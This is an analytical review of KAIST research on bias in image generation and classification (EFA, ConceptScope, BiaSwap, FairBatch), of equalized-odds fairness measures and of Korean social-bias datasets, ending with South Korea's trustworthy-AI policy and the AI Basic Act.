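*Averages over 36 occupations with simple prompts, from Park and colleagues. Lower is better for DR, higher for PSNR.*

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the pixels outside the person with the same pixels in Stable Diffusion's original picture. The scale is logarithmic, so for gender, EFA's score of about ten points more than the next-best method, Finetuning Diffusion, means about a tenth of the squared error. EFA also scores highest on similarity across the whole picture, including details such as a doctor's stethoscope, with 0.916 for gender and 0.938 for race, compared with 0.823 and 0.839 for the next-best method, Concept Algebra.

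Concept Algebra+ is Park and colleagues' own variant of a rival method. The original steers the picture with the general concept "person", while the variant uses "female person" and "male person". That change alone reduced the gender ratio from 0.59 to 0.02, below EFA's. Good balance seems to come mainly from naming the desired attribute explicitly, and EFA's added benefit is that it preserves the rest of the picture.

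The masks and penalties account for only part of that. Without masks in training, the gender ratio was 0.04 and the PSNR was 29.31, still well above that of every rival method. Without the penalty from step 2, the PSNR was 27.76. Park and colleagues suggest that cross-attention already concentrates on the person when the prompt names the opposite attribute, so the predictor can find the right region without a mask.

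EFA also worked when prompts named a setting, such as a nurse in a hospital, with ratios of 0.06 for both gender and race. When it balanced gender, race and age together, the ratio across the 16 combinations fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

One clear failure does not show up in the averages. For "guard", the gender ratio rose from 0.16 to 0.41, meaning the larger group grew from 58% to about 70% of the images. When the prompt placed the guard at a security post, the ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.38, still far from balance. Park and colleagues offer no explanation. The extra attention may have been too weak, or the classifier that labeled the images may have misclassified women in uniform as men.

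That classifier was CLIP, the model of images and captions that LASA also uses. It classified each picture as closer to "a woman" or "a man", and similarly as one of four races. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP model to process its prompts, so EFA may produce people who match CLIP's representation of a category especially well. Human raters would be a more independent check.

The experiments cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and EFA plugs into particular layers of it, so newer generators with other designs would need their own tests. Park and colleagues treat gender as binary, which they attribute to the limits of existing datasets and evaluation methods. Their racial categories are White, Black, Asian and Indian, so the classifier must put everyone else into one of these four.

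The deviation ratio also assumes that equal shares are the fair outcome for every occupation. Some users might instead want pictures to match the actual workforce or the population of a particular country. EFA could produce either, since users can change the probabilities of the draw without retraining. But the draw doesn't depend on the prompt, and equal probabilities would make little sense for a picture of a specific historical event. The ratio also differs from the usual measures of group fairness, which compare a model's decisions or error rates across groups.

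### ConceptScope: finding the bias in the dataset

EFA works only on a bias that somebody has already named, and Park and colleagues suggest combining it with automatic ways of finding biases. Choi and Lim, with Steffen Schneider and Choo, developed such a tool for collections of labelled photographs in *ConceptScope* (NeurIPS 2025). It examines the dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it.

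In ImageNet, for instance, about 75% of the photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show the animal on a beach and 15% underwater. ConceptScope finds such patterns without a list of things to look for. It first builds a dictionary of visual concepts from CLIP's internal features. CLIP divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because CLIP spreads each concept over many of them.

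A sparse autoencoder turns the 1,024 numbers describing each patch into 32,768 new ones, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given patch. It must be able to reconstruct the original numbers from these features. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent one recognisable thing, such as a texture, an object or an action. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images without using the class labels. They then discarded features that never responded strongly or that responded to too many images, which left 3,103 concepts. GPT-4o gave the concepts short names for about $7 in total, but these only help human readers and are not used in the analysis.

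### Sorting concepts into target, context and bias

A turtle's shell and a beach may both be common in turtle photographs, but only the shell defines the class. ConceptScope separates the two by covering parts of each image and measuring how CLIP's match with the class name changes. For a concept *c* and a class *y*, it computes two averages over images *x* of that class, called necessity (*N*) and sufficiency (*S*):

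$$N(c,y) = \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\, \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)}, \qquad S(c,y) = \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\, \frac{P(y \mid x \text{ with only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

*P* is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of the class name. Necessity is high if *P* falls when the concept's region is hidden, and sufficiency is high if *P* stays high when only that region is visible. The alignment score is the mean of necessity and sufficiency.

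In one photograph of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 without the region for "freight train" and rose to 0.27 with only that region. Necessity is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and the alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti made almost no difference.

Concepts whose alignment scores for a class are above a threshold are target concepts, which correspond to intrinsic attributes. The threshold is the average score for the class or somewhat higher, depending on the dataset. All other concepts are context. A context concept is also a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the context concepts. For the sea turtle, the shell and head are target concepts, while beach and underwater scenes are context, and the beach is common enough to be a bias concept too.

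This last rule applies to each class separately. If grass were equally common behind every breed of dog, the rule could flag it for every breed, even though grass would not help a classifier tell the breeds apart. A flagged concept is therefore a candidate for dataset bias, meaning a correlation with the label, and confirming it requires comparing the class with the others.

### How well ConceptScope finds concepts and biases

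Choi and Lim first tested whether individual features reliably detect known attributes. They compared ConceptScope with two captioning models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, and used a language model to decide whether each caption implied the attribute.

| Attributes | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
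| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

*F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on six labelled datasets, from Choi and Lim.*

Captions often lose detail, for example by reducing a dotted pattern to a "pattern". But the comparison favours ConceptScope, because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to pick the best feature for each attribute and also tuned its threshold, but did nothing similar for the captioning models. The scores are stronger evidence that the dictionary contains suitable features than that an unaided user would find them.

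A second test used datasets with known biases. For each bias, ConceptScope had to retrieve the ten test images that showed it most strongly. All ten were correct on Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) and on CelebA (celebrity portraits), where two rival methods also scored 100%. On the harder NICO++, between 72.9% and 74.0% were correct, depending on the strength of the bias, compared with 60.0% to 66.7% for the best rival, ViG-Bias. The rivals train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes, so they can miss a bias if the test set contains no images that conflict with the bias. ConceptScope avoids this problem by looking for biases directly in the training images.

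Choi and Lim then applied the tool to datasets without bias labels. In ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, they found that necklaces often appear on mannequins, that "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian settings, and that "ice skating rink" is associated with New York City. The average class had 2.45 bias concepts. These examples are plausible and easy to check by eye, but without labels no one can tell how many of the other flagged concepts are real biases or how many biases the tool missed.

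They also used the concepts to split ImageNet's test images into four groups, by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 pretrained classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong, followed by when only the target was strong, then when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. These classifiers seem to depend more on the object than on its usual surroundings, although the surroundings still help.

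A split like this could provide the labels for bias-conflicting images that the Align-Conflict score requires, but Choi and Lim did not test ConceptScope for this.

### Can ConceptScope detect CLIP's own biases?

ConceptScope builds its dictionary from CLIP features and sorts the concepts using CLIP similarity scores. If CLIP associates seabirds with the sea, ConceptScope might treat the sea as part of what defines a seabird.

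Choi and Lim tested this by cutting the birds out of 100 photographs of albatrosses and pasting them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's average similarity with the word "albatross" was 0.281 over the ocean and 0.252 over the forest, so CLIP does have this bias. ConceptScope still correctly classed the ocean as context. With the ocean background, the alignment score was 1.05 for the concept "seabird" and 0.83 for "ocean", because the score depends on how similarity changes when a region is hidden, and hiding the bird changed it much more.

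They also repeated the sorting with three CLIP models trained on different data. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. This is stronger evidence against quirks of a single model than against shared biases, since all three models learned from images and captions from the web.

The albatross test is also an easy case, because a bird and its background occupy different parts of the image, while a person's gender or age has no separate region. In a photograph of a female nurse, hiding everything that shows she is a woman would also hide much of the nurse. The match with "nurse" would then fall, so ConceptScope could class a gender cue as a target concept. Its perfect score on CelebA shows that it can find some biases in pictures of people, but Choi and Lim did not run a test like the albatross one on occupations.

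More fundamentally, the autoencoder can only separate information that CLIP has encoded. Choi and Lim acknowledge this and point to the low scores for emotions and textures. They recommend retraining the autoencoder, perhaps on a different underlying model, for images very different from those in ImageNet, such as medical images. They also note that the coarse patches make small objects hard to locate.

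### A thin record on bias in language

Very little of the group's large output on language seems to concern social bias.

The title that sounds closest is "Paraphrase Diversification Using Counterfactual Debiasing", from the AI conference AAAI in 2019, before Choo moved to KAIST. Paraphrase diversification means producing several different rewordings of a sentence, so "debiasing" here does not refer to the treatment of social groups. ML Anthology's *Choo, Jaegul* lists this paper among 94 from machine learning conferences between 2017 and 2026, and none of the language papers on the list has social bias in its title. Titles are weak evidence, since a paper on another subject may include a fairness test, but sustained research on social bias would probably show up in them.

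The list leaves out the main language conferences. NLPExplorer's page *Jaegul Choo* covers them and lists 24 papers up to 2024. One paper from that year concerns privacy, and another concerns translation artifacts, the traces that translation leaves in text, in this case in questions about images. These artifacts are a dataset problem, but not a social bias.

The closest work from 2025 is K-Viscuit, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, which Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) presented in *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*. It consists of multiple-choice questions about pictures from Korean culture, written by people and a model together, and its stated aim is to make such models culturally inclusive. A model that does badly on these questions would serve Korean users less well, which is a fairness concern in a broad sense, but the questions test cultural knowledge,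 not stereotypes or unequal treatment.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with the South Korean bank KakaoBank on a model that screens language models' prompts and answers for harmful content. It concentrates on finance, medicine and law, where technical jargon can hide a harmful request from a general filter. Choi and colleagues report that it beats WildGuard, an existing filter, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. These results measure content moderation, and a filter could do well on such a test and still block harmless questions from one group of users more often than from another.

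Other researchers at KAIST study social bias in language directly. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025), from Alice Oh's group, measured how often ten language models wrote neutral or biased continuations of story openings in English and Korean.

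## Fairness, robustness and South Korea's policy on trustworthy AI

For most of the period since 2020, Choo's group has presented debiasing as a way to make classifiers reliable, with fairness as a side benefit. In the 2021 paper on feature swapping, Lee and colleagues mention social equality only in a note on broader impacts at the end of the appendix, where they warn that reliance on peripheral features could make people distrust machine learning in tasks that involve safety or social equality.

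In the rest of that paper, gender in a face has the same role as colour in a digit, and the same losses and swapping step apply to both. Lee and colleagues concede that attributes such as age and gender are hard to separate completely, but treat this as a technical limit. Only Park and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on image generation, start from social stereotypes.

The older framing has a practical advantage, since one method can cover swamps, colours and gender without anyone labelling people by sex or race. But errors matter more with faces than with coloured digits, because a person whose face is misread may lose access to a service. It also matters whether the errors fall mostly on one sex, which accuracy on bias-conflicting images alone does not show.

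### Equalized odds on bFFHQ

Equalized odds is a common criterion of group fairness. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines it as requiring predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute given the true label. In bFFHQ, where most young faces are women and most old ones are men, the label is age and the sensitive attribute is gender. A classifier satisfies equalized odds on bFFHQ if it recognises young women and young men as young equally often, and old women and old men as old equally often.

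Let *A* be the accuracy on one of the four cells, with Y and O for young and old and W and M for women and men. The gap among the young is *A*<sub>YW</sub> − *A*<sub>YM</sub>, and the gap among the old is *A*<sub>OM</sub> − *A*<sub>OW</sub>. A positive value favours the faces that follow the correlation. The average of the two gaps is

$$\frac{(A_{YW}-A_{YM})+(A_{OM}-A_{OW})}{2}=\frac{A_{YW}+A_{OM}}{2}-\frac{A_{YM}+A_{OW}}{2}$$

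If the cells are the same size, the first term on the right is the accuracy on bias-aligned faces and the second is the accuracy on bias-conflicting faces. The average gap is the difference between them.

Kim and colleagues describe BiaSwap's test set as 2,000 faces with each attribute evenly spread, which implies about 500 faces for each combination of attributes. Their results fit this, since the mean of the two accuracies (74.8% for ordinary training and 79.0% for BiaSwap) nearly matches the accuracy they report for the unbiased test set (74.86% and 78.98%).

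| Method | Bias-aligned faces | Bias-conflicting faces | Mean accuracy | Average equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.60 | 51.03 | 74.8 | 47.6 |
| ReBias | 98.09 | 53.66 | 75.9 | 44.4 |
| BiaSwap | 99.13 | 58.87 | 79.0 | 40.3 |
| LfF | 59.85 | 55.61 | 57.7 | 4.2 |

*The first two columns are accuracies in per cent from Kim and colleagues. The other two follow from them, with the gap in percentage points.*

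The average could understate the problem, because the two gaps would partly cancel out if one favoured bias-conflicting faces. There is little room for this with ordinary training and BiaSwap, whose accuracy on bias-aligned faces is so close to 100% that no other group's can be much higher. There is much more room with LfF, and the published figures do not show whether its 4.2 points come from two small gaps or from two large ones in opposite directions. With roughly 1,000 faces in each half, sampling error adds about two points of uncertainty.

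The LfF result also comes from a single rerun, and LfF scored much higher on bias-conflicting faces in the 2024 paper on bias-contrastive pairs. Park and colleagues give no figure for bias-aligned faces in that paper, so the gap between the two groups in their experiments is unknown.

In their feature-swapping paper, Lee and colleagues left bias-aligned faces out of the bFFHQ test because even a biased classifier can get those right, which would inflate the score. That is sensible for measuring robustness, but a fairness comparison needs the excluded faces too.

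### Equal errors or fewer errors

By these figures, LfF comes closest to equalized odds but is also the least accurate classifier in the table, at about 58% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy is 4.6 points higher on bias-conflicting faces and almost 39 points lower on bias-aligned faces. The drop on bias-aligned faces therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the reduction in the accuracy gap between the two groups.

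Equalized odds does not penalise a classifier that is equally inaccurate for every group. A classifier that answers "young" for every face satisfies the criterion, and so does a coin toss. BiaSwap is more accurate than LfF on both halves of the test, so replacing it with LfF would make results worse on both. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a good reason not to judge a model only by the gap between groups.

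The case for equalized odds is that average accuracy does not show which groups the errors affect. Suppose a shop used the BiaSwap classifier, which has an overall accuracy of 79%, to check customers' ages. It would misjudge fewer than 1 in 100 of the young women and old men, but about 41 in 100 of the young men and old women. Equality matters even more when people compete for the same thing. If an employer uses a model to rank applicants, better predictions for one group can cause qualified people in a second group to lose places, even if the predictions about the second group are no worse than before.

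A reasonable compromise is to choose the most accurate model whose gap is within some limit. Neither method does well by that standard, since BiaSwap removes only about 7 of the 48 points and LfF is barely usable. More varied data seems to help much more. In the group's later comparison of debiasing methods, ordinary training produced a gap of only about five points when 20% of the training faces were bias-conflicting.

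### FairBatch: training for equal error rates

FairBatch comes from KAIST's School of Electrical Engineering. Roh and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. KAIST's announcement, *Professor Steven Euijong Whang and Professor Changho Suh's Research Team*, describes it as a way to address models that discriminate against particular groups.

Unlike BiaSwap and LfF, the method requires a group label for each training example. It uses these labels to change the mix of groups in the training batches.

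1. It measures the current model's error for each combination of label and group.
2. It finds the label for which the groups' errors differ most.
3. For that label, it draws more examples from the group with the higher error and fewer from the other.

For label *y* and two groups, 0 and 1, the third step is

$$\lambda_y \leftarrow \lambda_y + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(L_{y,0}-L_{y,1})$$

where λ<sub>y</sub> is the probability of drawing an example of group 0 with that label, *L* is the error and α is a small fixed step. When there is only one λ to adjust, Roh and colleagues prove that it ends up within one step of its best value. The proof needs mathematical conditions that deep networks generally do not meet, so for image models the evidence is experimental.

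They tested equal opportunity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison as equalized odds, but for only one label. The disparity between men and women fell from 0.239 to 0.022, while accuracy stayed at 68.1%.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained network on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs, to predict age group with race as the sensitive attribute. The equalized-odds disparity fell from 0.311 to 0.220 without a loss of accuracy. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest reduced the disparity further, to 0.139, but as on bFFHQ, the model with the lowest disparity was also the least accurate, putting only 46.6% of faces in the right age group.

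These disparities are measured on a different scale from the bFFHQ gaps. Roh and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate instead of with the other group, and report the largest difference instead of the average. With two equal groups, each group's difference from the overall rate is half the difference between the groups, so ordinary training on bFFHQ would score at least 0.24 on their measure.

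FairBatch can only help groups that have been labelled, whereas LfF and BiaSwap might reduce a bias that nobody has noticed. However, FairBatch keeps measuring the gap it is meant to close, a check that the other two lack. On bFFHQ, FairBatch would also have to draw the same 192 bias-conflicting faces repeatedly, and the feature-swapping experiments suggest that repeating examples works less well than adding varied ones.

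None of these methods reliably corrects discriminatory labels. A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions satisfies equalized odds if it reproduces those decisions exactly, however unfair they were. For cases like this, Roh and colleagues suggest making the rates of positive predictions similar across groups, regardless of the labels.

### Which groups to compare in South Korea

The results of a fairness test also depend on which groups it compares. Most South Koreans would fall into one of EFA's racial categories, "Asian", so its race test would not measure most of the distinctions that matter in the country.

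Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), mainly from NAVER and Seoul National University, built *KoSBI*, a dataset of Korean text based on local distinctions. They took its categories from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the grounds of discrimination used by South Korea's National Human Rights Commission. The dataset covers 72 groups in 15 categories, including gender and religion as well as region of origin within Korea (eight groups), marital status (six) and family form (five).

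The dataset has 34,214 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair sets up a context about a group, and the second continues it. NAVER's language model HyperCLOVA generated the sentences, and a majority vote of three crowd workers decided whether each was labelled safe or unsafe. An otherwise harmless phrase such as "Yes, that is true" counts as unsafe if it agrees with a prejudiced statement.

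Classifiers trained on older Korean hate-speech datasets had F1 scores between 38% and 53% on KoSBI, while the best one trained on KoSBI reached 71%. That classifier had the advantage of training on the same kind of sentences it was tested on, but the others' low scores suggest that the older datasets miss much implied prejudice. Lee and colleagues then had three language models write several continuations for each context and kept the one that the classifier rated safest. Human raters found that this reduced social bias by 16.47 percentage points on average.

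The labels are noisy, however. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.459 for the contexts and 0.256 for the second sentences. Some disagreement about implied prejudice is unavoidable, but it limits the precision of any score based on these labels.

Photographs could not represent many of the groups in KoSBI, because a face does not show which province someone comes from or whether they are divorced. A job application might include these details, and a language model that screens applications could use them in its decisions. KoSBI does not test for this because it covers harmful sentences, not decisions. A fairness test for hiring in South Korea could take its groups from KoSBI and compare error rates between them, as FairBatch does.

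### What South Korean policy requires

South Korean policy treats fairness as a goal but does not prescribe a measure such as equalized odds. In May 2021, a few months after the chatbot Iruda went offline over abusive remarks about minorities, the Ministry of Science and ICT published a strategy for trustworthy AI. The strategy relied on voluntary action by companies. The government promised to fund research on explainable, fair and robust AI, and to provide practical guidance and support for certification.

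The ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, then published a voluntary guidebook for developers. Three of its 15 requirements concern bias in the training data, the model and the implemented system. These requirements are the part of the policy closest to the work of Choo's group, since ConceptScope is designed to find bias in data and BiaSwap to reduce it in models.

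The AI Basic Act has been binding since 22 January 2026. It puts special duties on businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring, loan decisions and medical care. These businesses must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records, but these duties do not include equal error rates across groups.

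The Act's closest provision only requires businesses to make an effort to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. Under the accompanying decree, the assessment should identify the people and rights that might be affected. A business could use it to compare error rates for women and men, but neither the Act nor the decree requires that comparison. For image generators, the Act requires businesses to disclose that AI made the pictures. EFA changes the mix of people in such pictures, and the Act has no rule about that mix.

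According to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, enforcement in the first year has focused on guidance instead of penalties. The headline's praise for this approach comes from Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in light regulation.

Six months after the Act took effect, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry still had questions about what counts as high-impact AI. This directly affects fairness, because the special duties don't apply to systems outside that category. Amendments that took effect on 21 July provide support for people who are vulnerable where AI is concerned, which seems closer to promoting fair access than to equalizing error rates.

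In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact category to AI that strongly influences how employers assign jobs, allocate tasks and manage staff. Another would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups.

In November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation. South Korea is therefore more likely to introduce any duty to test for bias by amending an existing law than by passing a new one.

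### Shared funding, but little sign of influence

Funding is the clearest link between Choo's research and this policy. The papers on BiaSwap, feature swapping, the bias-contrastive pair and EFA all acknowledge funding from the ministry's AI Graduate School Program at KAIST. But that programme supports a whole school, and KAIST won its place in 2019, two years before the strategy.

The other public grants named in the papers are not specifically for fairness either. One that supported both 2021 papers was for "human image synthesis and discrimination technology", where "discrimination" presumably means telling synthetic images from real ones. The Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub project also funded EFA. Kakao companies supported the work on feature swapping and the bias-contrastive pair.

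The ministry did fund research specifically on bias. Changho Suh, one of FairBatch's authors, had a grant to develop a framework for analysing, detecting and mitigating bias in AI models and training data. The grant number dates from 2019, so this project also seems to predate the strategy.

There seems to be no public record of Choo advising on the strategy, the Act or the guidebook, or taking a public position on fairness policy. Nor is there any sign that a Korean agency uses ReBias, BiaSwap, EFA or ConceptScope to test products. Advisory work is often not publicly documented, so this does not rule out influence. But the shared funding and interest in bias are not evidence of influence, and ReBias appeared a year before the strategy.

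KoSBI has a more direct link to policy through its last author, Jung-Woo Ha, who left NAVER in 2025 to become the president's senior secretary for AI. He appears to be the Ha Jung-woo who chaired the committee's November meeting as its standing vice-chair. This does not show that the dataset has shaped the law.
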